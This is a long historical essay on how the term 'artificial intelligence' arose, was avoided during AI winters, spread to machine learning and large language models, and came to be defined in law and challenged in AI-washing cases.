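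Many accounts treat the report as a major cause of the slowdown in British research that followed. In the United States, a Defense Department study was just as negative, and funding fell there too. But the name stayed in use. In 1982 Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer of Cambridge reviewed "Artificial Intelligence research in the UK" and recommended strengthening Edinburgh. Even Lighthill still used the term that year, writing that the changes after his report had helped "AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". The British government was more cautious about the name, and its Alvey programme, launched in 1983, funded much of this research as "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

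### McDermott's warning about names

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field's language came from inside it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) placed AI on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He especially criticized what he called wishful mnemonics.

A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program. The computer treats it as an arbitrary label, so the programmer can choose any name. A researcher who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research is supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling that part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage at length.

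Suppose the program compares each sentence it receives with 200 stored patterns and prints the reply attached to the closest match. The name UNDERSTAND makes this look like a crude beginning of understanding, which more patterns might improve. If the same program were named G0034, it would look like a table of replies, and the researcher would have to argue that it had something to do with understanding.

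Some names were less obviously wishful. Paine (2009) notes in a blog post that McDermott spent three pages on "is a". Programs of the period stored facts as links between labels, such as a link marked "is a" from "Fido" to "dog". The link may only let the program copy what it has stored about dogs to Fido. English speakers use "is a" for several relations, so a programmer who reads the label as English can easily credit the program with distinctions it does not make.

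McDermott was writing about names inside programs, but the same question applies to "artificial intelligence". The name seems defensible for a field, because a field can be named after its goal. People speak of fusion power research without assuming that fusion already supplies their power. The name becomes a problem when it is applied to a product, because a buyer will reasonably take it as a description of what the product does.

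### A winter of renaming

In the early 1980s, companies bought many products sold as artificial intelligence. Most were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by human specialists. A medical system might contain the rule that if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is a possible diagnosis. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) quotes the standard AI textbook's claim that "nearly every major U.S. corporation had its own AI group".

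McDermott chaired the 1984 panel because he thought expectations had run too high. He described a worst case in which the big government programmes fail, the companies lose interest and funding dries up. Then "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Some of his colleagues, he said, called this condition the "AI Winter". So one of the earliest descriptions of an AI winter includes renaming as one of its symptoms. (McDermott did not think it was likely to happen.)

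Another panellist, Roger Schank of Yale, worried that there were too few trained people to fill the corporate AI groups and that many members had only read a book on the subject. He expected company presidents to blame AI when the groups' products disappointed, and to tell the Secretary of Defense's staff so. Schank also recalled telling a colleague that his new educational software used some ideas from AI research but had no AI in it. The colleague replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?"

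The bust came a few years later, when expert systems turned out to be brittle, failing on cases their rules didn't cover, and sales slumped. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that groups inside companies could no longer win money or respect by associating themselves with AI, and some carried on under other names. The idea behind expert systems, automating a process by encoding its rules, came back in the 1990s as "business logic".

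The substitutes were not synonyms for AI. Most named a particular technique or use.

| Name | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Expert systems, knowledge-based systems | Programs that apply rules and facts supplied by people |
| Business logic | The same kind of rules inside company software |
| Machine learning | Programs that fit a model to data |
| Computational intelligence | Increasingly, neural networks and methods modelled on evolution |
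| Software agents | Programs that carry out tasks for a user, often online |
| Informatics, analytics | Almost any work with data |

An earlier case came in the 1960s, when the American government concluded that useful machine translation was not in sight and cut its funding. In a reader comment on *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a former student of one of the researchers involved recalls that they then rebranded their subject as computational linguistics.

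The evidence that people avoided the term "artificial intelligence" is mostly personal recollection. Mitchell, who received her doctorate in 1990, was advised not to use it on job applications. She adds that people in machine learning were often quick to distinguish their field from AI, which had a bad name by then. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), researchers turned to titles such as "informatics" and "analytics".

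The Semantic Web, an example from the 2000s, was a plan to label the contents of web pages so that programs could reason about them. It relied on logic and knowledge representation, which were traditional AI subjects, and its founders hoped that software agents would use it to run errands for people. Yet the main classification of computer science lists it under information systems. In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) looked at more than a dozen charts of AI's history and found it in none of them. As a possible explanation, they repeat a suggestion by Ora Lassila, one of the Semantic Web's founders, that researchers avoided the term AI because of its poor reputation.

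Some researchers did without the AI label for reasons other than its bad reputation. IBM's speech recognition group began in the 1970s, well before the bust, and did not regard its statistical methods as AI, although ARPA classed its own speech programme as AI. Arthur Samuel had used "machine learning" in 1959 for his checkers program, so the term was not a euphemism invented in the winter, and many researchers on pattern recognition and learning had long seen themselves as a community separate from AI. Other names also fell out of favour. In the early 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others avoided "neural networks" because the subject was controversial within AI.

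### What word counts can show

Readers of *The history of "artificial intelligence"* describe a peak around 1986 in how often the phrase appears in Google Books' scanned books, as a share of all the text from each year. "Neural networks" began to climb at about that time, overtook "artificial intelligence" around 1990 and peaked around 1995, while "machine learning" rose slowly until the mid-2010s. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that attendance at AI conferences also peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Because the two measures are separate, their agreement on 1986 is decent evidence that interest in AI under that name fell.

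"Software agents" followed the opposite pattern. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found 39 results for the phrase in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, for 1985 to 1989, 15,700 for 2000 to 2004, and 16,300 for 2010 to 2014. But over those last ten years, the phrase's share of the text in Google Books fell by more than two fifths. Raw counts can hold steady simply because academics publish more, so they are a poor guide to whether a term's relative use is falling.

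Small differences in the search matter even more. In the same study, annual results for the exact phrase "software agents" peaked at about 5,230, while those for the looser search "software agent" peaked at about 413,000. According to the study, Google Scholar also includes duplicates, covers some fields and languages poorly, and returns documents that mention a term only in passing, and the figures are indicative.

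Word counts don't show why a word became less common. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" fall both when a laboratory closes and when it changes its name. The phrase's meaning also changes over time, as one of the same readers points out. In a book from 1985 it usually refers to programs that reason with symbols and rules, and in a recent one it probably refers to neural networks.

### Why the name was still there in 2010

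The field did split, as Lighthill had forecast. Two general conferences, IJCAI and AAAI's own, had once dominated it, but by the early 2010s its researchers were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. They still used the general name, partly because universities change more slowly than markets. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. In 1995, in the middle of the slump, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard textbook around the world. MIT merged its AI laboratory with its computer science laboratory in 2003 and kept both names. In 2007 the AAAI dropped "American" from its name but kept "Artificial Intelligence".

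People had mostly renamed their own projects, products and specialities. They had much less reason to rename the whole field, and no substitute suited it well. "Expert systems" left out programs that learn from examples, and "machine learning" did not cover those that follow handwritten rules. Some researchers used a substitute alongside the old name. For example, *On McDermott's First Critique* (Israel, 1987) appeared in a journal called *Computational Intelligence*, while Israel worked at an Artificial Intelligence Center.

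McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to state a goal, and it did not commit researchers to a method. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* notes that the name's connotations have shifted with the dominant approach. Neural networks are the clearest example. The Dartmouth proposal listed them among its seven topics, but by the 1980s they had vanished from AI textbooks. Russell and Norvig brought them back in 1995, in one chapter out of 27. Researchers who built neural networks in the 2000s mostly called their work machine learning, but the standard textbook already counted it as artificial intelligence.

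## How did large language models come to be called intelligence?

The basic idea of a large language model is older than the habit of calling it artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM wanted a computer to turn recorded speech into text. Many words sound alike, so the program also used the probability of each word given the word before it. If "New" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of English text and "York" follows it 600 times, the program gives "York" a probability of 0.6 after "New" and chooses it over "yolk" when the recording is unclear. Such counts need a lot of text. As Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, the group found most of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

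An LLM makes the same kind of estimate with a neural network that can take thousands of earlier words into account. Researchers called both kinds of program "language models", and usually described the subject as natural language processing. The neural networks also went by other names, mainly machine learning, deep learning and big data. Haigh says this was because the AI winter had left a stigma, and because neural network specialists felt more comfortable outside groups such as the AAAI, where people who worked with symbols and rules dominated. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning researchers to join its programme committee and found that few were interested.

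IBM had no such reservations by then. That same year its question-answering system Watson beat the human champions of the television quiz "Jeopardy!", and the company promoted it as artificial intelligence. Watson worked by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the question. Jelinek's group had also used statistics on language, but without calling it AI. IBM's record supports Haigh's argument, made in a set of lecture slides, that the use of the AI brand depends more on people, institutions and funding than on technical content.

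### The company laboratories

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition competition. It beat programs that specialists had refined for years, and technology companies began hiring people who could build such networks. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, whose earlier networks had read handwritten digits on cheques. A month later Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose stated mission was to "solve" intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

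*Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Katz, 2017) lists eleven academics who went to run AI laboratories at companies including Google, Facebook, Apple, Uber and Amazon. Each had published between 5 and 58 papers at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference. They could continue their machine learning research in these jobs, but it was now called AI.

Katz argues that the companies rebranded "big data" as AI to promote the idea that analyzing huge data sets could run much of society. In a database of academic and media sources, mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had become popular. The share of NIPS papers that used the phrase at least once roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, but that increase began in the 2000s, before most of these laboratories existed. The companies probably sped up a change that had already started.

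Researchers who lived through the shift from "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" give a mixed account of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Music and Performance* (2020), written by artists and programmers, describes the shift as happening after 2012. It says the new term brought publicity and created "research and business incentives", but also caught on because the programs had become more capable. The artists and programmers mostly kept to "machine learning" for their own algorithms. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, says the term took over machine learning from outside, through funding programmes and public communication, and that this put pressure on what people studied.

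Vendors had a simpler motive. In a post on its own website, the software company SAP (2017) explained that organisations had long used automated statistics under names such as data mining and predictive analytics. Analysts and vendors avoided those names when they wanted to stress what was new, because the names were old. ("Artificial intelligence" was older than any of them, but few customers had bought anything under that name since the 1980s.)

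### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game go. The next month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *This year's Founders' Letter* (2016) that the world would move "from mobile first to an AI first world". BuzzFeed News highlighted that line and the letter's mention of AlphaGo. Pichai said much the same to financial analysts on an earnings call, where, according to TechRadar, he also called AlphaGo's victory an extraordinary achievement.

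Two years later Google renamed its research division "Google AI". Howard (2018), in *Introducing Google AI*, attributed the change to Google's increasing emphasis on "implementing machine learning techniques in nearly everything we do". By then Google evidently expected readers to treat "AI" and "machine learning" as interchangeable.

The press also applied the name "AI" to language software. In December 2016 *The New York Times Magazine* ran a long article, "The Great A.I. Awakening", largely about Google's decision to rebuild its translation service on neural networks. Half a century earlier, researchers had renamed machine translation "computational linguistics" to escape its bad reputation.

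ChatGPT's direct predecessors came out of this work on translation. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI called the program a language model and compared it with others on natural language processing tasks. But OpenAI had described itself since its founding in 2015 as an "artificial intelligence research company", so whatever it released was likely to reach the public as AI, even if nobody had first decided that a language model was intelligent.

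OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage in the six months before the release with coverage afterwards. The average number of articles in its sample rose from 132 a month to 842, and Google searches followed the same pattern. At most of the outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, and many readers came to see AI as something they could talk to.

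The name also suited chatbots better than it had suited most earlier products. The Dartmouth proposal defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Few people would call a program intelligent for ranking advertisements, but they readily call a person intelligent for explaining a tax form or writing a working program. Chatbots could do both, so users had their own reasons to find the companies' label natural.

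Once the public associated AI with ChatGPT, other products could benefit from being called AI. Axios' *In tech, everything is labeled "AI" now* (2023) blamed an investment bubble for encouraging companies to put the label on "anything that moves". Its examples included Paul McCartney telling the BBC that AI was helping to finish a Beatles record. The software separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old cassette. The film-makers who developed the technique for a 2021 documentary had nicknamed it MAL, for "machine-assisted learning".

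Bender (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, that the term groups protein prediction, chess, translation and chatbots as if one technology did them all, when each system is built for its own purpose. That was a fair description of Google's systems in 2016, when its Go-playing program could not translate text. It fits current LLMs less well, because the same program translates, writes software and proves theorems.

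### Counting the word

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers thirty years of press coverage, ending just as the relabelling was taking hold. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published since January 1986 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found roughly 8,000. They paid three people to rate how closely each paragraph related to AI, and kept those with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. They then calculated the share of each year's articles that contained at least one such paragraph.

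The share fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and began rising steeply in late 2009, three years before AlexNet and more than six before AlphaGo. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise unclear, but note that it followed early successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting, which Horvitz had helped lead, where AI researchers discussed the long-term future of their field. Because the search included "robot", the share measures interest in the subject more than use of the name, and one newspaper is a narrow sample.

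Most newer counts are based on company reports and calls with investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) uses 10-K forms, the annual reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks separately whether annual reports describe using AI and whether they describe it as a risk. John Butters of the data company FactSet counts the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, whose executives say "AI" on quarterly calls with investors. The early figure comes from *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls* (2023) and the recent one from *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (2026).

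| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K forms that mention AI | 13% in 2020, 19% in 2022 | 35% in 2023, 51% in 2024 |
| Annual reports that mention a risk from AI | 3% in 2020 | 41% in 2025 |
| S&P 500 companies citing "AI" on an earnings call | 177 in summer 2023 | 337 in spring 2026 |

The share of 10-K forms mentioning AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, faster than most large companies change their software. Some companies must have started describing existing systems as AI, or commenting on AI because investors now asked about it. But *The AI Risk Observatory* found that in 2025 only 7% of reports mentioned AI solely in general or ambiguous terms.

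It is less clear that investors reward the word. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, the shares of companies that cited "AI" on their calls rose by 13.1% on average, against 7.7% for the rest. Yet the median company that cited it gained 5.5% and the median company that did not gained 6.2%, according to Butters. A small number of very large gains can explain the higher average. The label may matter more to young companies, which have little else to show. The London investment firm MMC Ventures reported in 2019 that start-ups working on AI raised between 15% and 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. It also examined 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found no evidence of AI that mattered to the business in about 40% of them. (Often an outside website had classified them, and the company had no reason to complain.)

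### Ultraintelligent, general, super

As the term "AI" spread to ordinary products, people who still used it to mean a machine with the full range of human abilities needed another name. They had several to choose from, all containing the word "intelligence".

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

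The argument depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which Good's definition doesn't settle. If each machine is 10% better at design than the last but each improvement is 20% harder than the last, progress slows down instead of exploding.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He was worried about an arms race, and used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in practically any industrial or military operation. He wanted to distinguish these systems from the specialised programs that people already called AI.

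Hardly anyone noticed when Gubrud's paper used the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays about building machines that think, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested the same phrase. Neither man knew about Gubrud's paper. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in 2007, and Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. McCarthy had not needed the word "general" in 1955, because there were no AI products yet that people could confuse with the goal of building a thinking machine.

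The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence," which he used in a 1998 article and as the title of a widely read 2014 book. He defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Like Good's term, it implies that minds can be ranked on a scale, as psychologists had ranked people. Bostrom's definition does not require a single factor like Spearman's, since a machine could be far ahead on every ability separately.

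Companies then wrote these words into their plans. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to making sure that AGI benefits everyone, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Gubrud's definition, which began with the brain, this one doesn't mention it.

AGI also became a contract term. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI, so the companies had to define it. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion in profit. A profit target is easier to check than a claim about a mind, but a narrow system, such as a very good advertising program, could in principle meet it. A revised agreement in October 2025 required a panel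 of independent experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

"Superintelligence" moved from books to company names in about a decade. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who built AlexNet with Hinton, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta put its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

Apple avoided the term "AI" for longer than most companies. At its developers' conference in June 2023, it said that the iPhone's improved autocorrect used "a transformer language model", an accurate term that most customers would not have understood. A year later it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features that rewrite messages, summarise notifications and make pictures. The new name had the same initials as "artificial intelligence" but left out "artificial", a word Herbert Simon had disliked.

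Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" for everything that American law calls artificial intelligence, a far larger category than Bostrom's.

### What the law counts as AI

American law has more than one definition of AI, but the most widely used is in Title 15, section 9401(3), of the U.S. Code (2022). Congress passed it at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Its first sentence repeats almost word for word a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. Aspen Digital, which collects legal definitions of AI, lists the OECD text among those that later definitions derive from. The OECD revised its wording in 2023, and the European Union followed the revision closely in Article 3(1) of its AI Act of 2024.

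| Element | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | OECD, 2023 wording | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A machine-based system | The same | The same |
| Objectives | Set by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| What it produces | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" | The same, plus "content" |
| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | Can influence physical or virtual ones | Can influence physical or virtual ones |
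| How it works | Perceives environments, turns perceptions into models automatically, uses the models to form options | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Designed for "varying levels" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | "May" adapt |

The two newer texts reflect how the technology had changed in the meantime. "Content" covers programs that write text and make pictures. "Implicit" objectives cover systems that learn from examples, whose developers never write down all of the finished program's objectives. The American text has neither word, but it still applies to LLMs because they predict tokens.

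Several of the clauses exclude very little. "Varying levels" of autonomy can include a very low level, and saying that a system "may" adapt doesn't require it to. Norbert Wiener's thermostat satisfies the OECD's 2019 wording and the first sentence of the American definition, because it is a machine with an objective set by a person, and its decisions to turn the heating on and off influence a real room. The second sentence of the American definition probably excludes it, since a simple thermostat compares two numbers and doesn't build a model.

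The European Union's AI Act uses the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. According to an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. But the same passage includes programs that infer from knowledge people have encoded, as the expert systems of the 1980s did. Applying a rule is hard to distinguish from inferring from one, and in February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines to help companies tell the difference. The guidelines exclude very simple forecasts from the definition, such as predicting a price from its past average.

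The word "intelligence" appears in these definitions only as part of the term they define. None of them refers to understanding or to how well a system performs. A program that predicts badly is as much an AI system as one that predicts well, whereas people don't call someone intelligent for giving wrong answers. Covering both kinds of program is sensible for a regulator, because a bad program that decides who gets a loan needs at least as much supervision as a good one.

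An older American definition does refer to human minds. Section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act lists five kinds of AI, which Aspen Digital also reproduces. They include systems for tasks that require "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning", systems designed "to think or act like a human", and systems designed to act rationally, such as "an intelligent software agent". The list resembles the classification in the opening chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they use humans or rationality as the standard. Congress did not define what makes cognition human-like or an agent intelligent.

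### AI washing

AI washing means falsely claiming that a product uses AI, or exaggerating how much it does. The name comes from "greenwashing", which means making false or exaggerated environmental claims.

The SEC announced its first cases in March 2024. One was against Delphia, an investment adviser that had told clients it used artificial intelligence to turn their data, such as social media and spending records, into predictions about which companies would do well. According to the SEC, Delphia had never used its clients' data this way. It admitted this to the agency's examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim. The company paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

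A larger case followed in April 2025, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger with fraud. Saniger had founded Nate, an app that offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap, and had raised more than $42 million from investors by telling them that AI did this without human help. The prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand.

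Both cases depended on factual questions, whether Delphia used the data and whether people did Nate's work, so neither required a court to decide what intelligence is. The American definition is so broad that a company running almost any predictive model can truthfully say it uses AI. Regulators can therefore punish false claims about AI, but not claims that are flattering and true.

Researchers have tried to measure flattering claims about AI by comparing what companies say with what they do. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese firms, describes earlier work that counted AI keywords in annual reports and compared the counts with patents, research spending or the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. A firm can avoid detection by the keyword count if it writes soberly and exaggerates in its promotional pictures, so the study analyses images too. Measures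 of what companies do can also mislead, because a firm that rents an LLM from a supplier, as many now do, may use AI all day without patents or specialists and would look much like a firm that was lying.

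## Why did this word hold when others faded?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, "artificial intelligence" had outlasted most of the names that once competed with it. There are at least seven explanations, and they often address different questions. McCarthy's reason for choosing the word in 1955 may have little to do with why universities kept it in the 1990s, or why people now use it for a chatbot. A good explanation also has to account for why other names faded, because several had the same advantages.

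| Name | What it referred to | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | A theory of control and communication | Its vocabulary entered everyday speech, but the science lost its separate identity in the United States |
| Expert systems | A method, applying rules supplied by specialists | Fell out of favour along with the method |
| Big data | An ingredient, very large data sets | Companies moved much of the same work under the name AI |
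| Artificial intelligence | A goal | Still in use |

"Expert systems" is the most surprising term to fade. According to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, expert systems rose as an alternative to "the tainted brand of artificial intelligence". The term later faded, and "artificial intelligence" came back into use.

"Intelligence" probably lasted partly because it names a goal. When a method fails, its name can fall out of use, but people who miss a goal can blame the method and try another. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes a parallel from the 1990s, when governments and cities invested in projects for an "information superhighway". When projects failed, officials blamed the particular circumstances and paid for more projects instead of reconsidering the promise.

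### Cooperation without agreement

People can work together without agreeing on what they are working on. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its founder, Annie Alexander, was a rich amateur naturalist, and its director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment shapes evolution. They relied on amateur collectors, university administrators and hired field hands. A squirrel might be a prize to a collector, a day's wages to a field hand and evidence about evolution to Grinnell, but all three could recognise it as the same squirrel.

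Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for every group to recognise. Its meaning is loose when the groups use it together and precise within each group. It can be an idea as well as a physical object.

"Artificial intelligence" fits this description well. Newell and Simon wanted to explain human thought, McCarthy wanted to study problem-solving apart from humans, and the armed services wanted useful machines. All of them could support an artificial intelligence laboratory. The field did not need to agree on a definition later, either. *Defining definition* (2021) used text-mining software to analyse published definitions of AI and concludes that there is no sign of a dominant one, 66 years after the Dartmouth proposal. The most common opening, "branch of computer science", had a probability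 of only 15%, and the word "machine" appeared in about 12% of the definitions.

But a flexible term can also fail. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) gives the example of "resilience" in sustainability research, which did not bring different groups together because their understandings of it overlapped too little. Cybernetics is a harder case because it did bring groups together. Its conferences in New York drew mathematicians, anthropologists, psychologists and physiologists. When they quarrelled about the meaning of "digital", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ended the argument by saying, "We will use the words as best we can." American Heritage calls "cybernetics" a "usefully vague neologism" that turned up in the titles of books as different as *Psycho-Cybernetics* and *The Cybernetic ESP Breakthrough*. But vagueness was not enough to keep the word in wide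 use, and universities now have AI laboratories where they might have had departments of cybernetics.

Star and Griesemer gave equal credit to Grinnell's strict instructions for collecting and labelling specimens, which made everyone's contributions usable. AI researchers may have had something similar in their shared tools, such as Lisp, the programming language McCarthy designed. "Information", another word from the cybernetics years, did better than "cybernetics". Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* attributes this chiefly to the equations behind "information". "Artificial intelligence" never had such equations, so it must have lasted for some other reason.

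### The cost of changing a name

Rip and Voß explain how a loose name can become a permanent one. Scientists propose an umbrella term to attract money for different kinds of research, while officials look for promising fields to justify their budgets. The term is fragile at first but gains force once both sides use it to make deals, sometimes after a single event. Research centres, journals and degree courses then adopt it.

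"Nanotechnology" had such an event. The word dates from 1974, but for decades many scientists called their work materials science or chemistry. Then in 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other governments joined a funding race, and institutes put the word in their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still appearing. Rip and Voß expected these investments to remain after the hype passed. Research on sustainability had no comparable event, and "sustainability science", "earth system science" and "global change research" remained competing labels.

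Economists would call it lock-in when a name persists because of what people have built on it. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep learning because nearly every keyboard they come across has that layout. To see how a group can get stuck, suppose that 100 laboratories use the same name for their field, and that each would gain 2 points from a more accurate one. But each also loses 1 point for every ten laboratories whose name differs from its own, because its papers become harder to find and its students harder to place. A laboratory that changes alone gains 2 points and loses almost 10. If all 100 changed together, each would gain 2 points and lose nothing. The laboratories can therefore all keep the old name even though they would all prefer the new one.

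AI had built up these investments early, and in prestigious places. According to Communications of the ACM, four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award in its first decade were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon. The four had founded the leading American centres for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which still rank as the country's top three computer science programmes. A researcher who dropped the term "artificial intelligence" gave up a name that those universities used.

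Cybernetics had much less institutional support in the United States. In *The rise and fall of cybernetics*, Powers (1984) asked whether any university had ever had a department, or even a chair, of cybernetics. The University of Reading in England had a department, but such departments were rare. The name did better in the Soviet Union. According to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the Soviets first dismissed cybernetics as a "bourgeois science" and adopted it late. They then founded whole institutes of it, and Moscow State University still has a Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics, founded in 1970. The name lasted longest where institutions had adopted it, but Soviet and American politics differed in many other ways, so this is far from a clean test of whether institutions made the difference.

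Lock-in may also explain why the name spread so easily to other languages. The German *künstliche Intelligenz* and the French *intelligence artificielle* are word-for-word translations. The name succeeded in France even though, as Carson found, the French never shared the American enthusiasm for IQ, which suggests that its success didn't depend on the prestige of intelligence testing. French researchers probably took the name from a field that already had journals and conferences.

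Still, organisations do change names when they act together. The NIPS conference became NeurIPS in 2018 and continued to grow. Lock-in also explains only why people keep a name they already have. When OpenAI described itself as an artificial intelligence company in 2015, it was new and had no old laboratories or journals to protect, so its founders must have thought the name was useful.

### One word, two meanings

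Grinnell and his collectors knew they looked at the same animals differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) contrasts this with a "counterfeit boundary object", a term that groups understand in incompatible ways while each assumes the others share its meaning. The paper is about psychological vocabulary in AI governance, but the idea also fits a customer who imagines a thinking machine and a vendor who means a statistical model.

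Sometimes one side gains from the misunderstanding. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that much of the field's vocabulary works this way. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. This is usually innocent, and people understand one another well enough.
2. AI researchers take a familiar word, often one about minds, and give it a narrow technical definition.
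3. The word reaches investors, journalists and officials who know only the familiar meaning. They conclude that a program can do more than the definition implies.
4. If someone objects, the speaker can retreat to the definition and deny having claimed anything more.
5. Words that attract attention help researchers to publish, companies to sell and journalists to find readers. All of them repeat the words, which become common knowledge.

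LaCroix and colleagues call the combination of suggestion and retreat "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". One of their examples is "chain of thought". Suppose three pens cost £2 and someone asks an LLM how many pens £10 will buy. The program can print an answer at once, or first print that £10 is five times £2 and that five times three is 15. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised the second method, defined a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" that lead to the answer. They said they were leaving open whether the network was actually reasoning, but their paper's title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Someone who reads only the title will think that the programs reason, and anyone who objects can be pointed to the caveat.

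The last step makes such a word hard to dislodge. Most people now accept that LLMs "hallucinate", meaning that they produce false information, without asking for a definition. Someone who says that LLMs do not hallucinate seems to be denying that they make these errors, and has to explain that they object to the word.

"Artificial intelligence" has the same two levels. American law applies the term to almost any program that makes predictions, while many customers imagine something like a human mind. A company can rely on the legal meaning and still profit from the popular one, even if nobody plans it. LaCroix and colleagues count a use of a term as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if the speaker is sincere.

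That makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, since almost any technical term with an everyday meaning could qualify. A double meaning also evidently doesn't always lead people to expect too much. According to Communications of the ACM, computer "memory" was once as jarring a borrowing from biology as "electronic brain". It completed the first steps of the argument, yet nobody now expects a laptop to recall the past the way a person does.

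The theory explains the late 1980s and the 1990s less well. "Artificial intelligence" was as ambiguous then as it is now, but many researchers and companies avoided the term because their audiences associated it with broken promises. The theory also fits McCarthy badly. LaCroix and colleagues treat the 1955 name as a strategic choice to attract attention and funding, but the evidence that it helped with funding is weak, and McCarthy did not fall back on a narrow definition when challenged.

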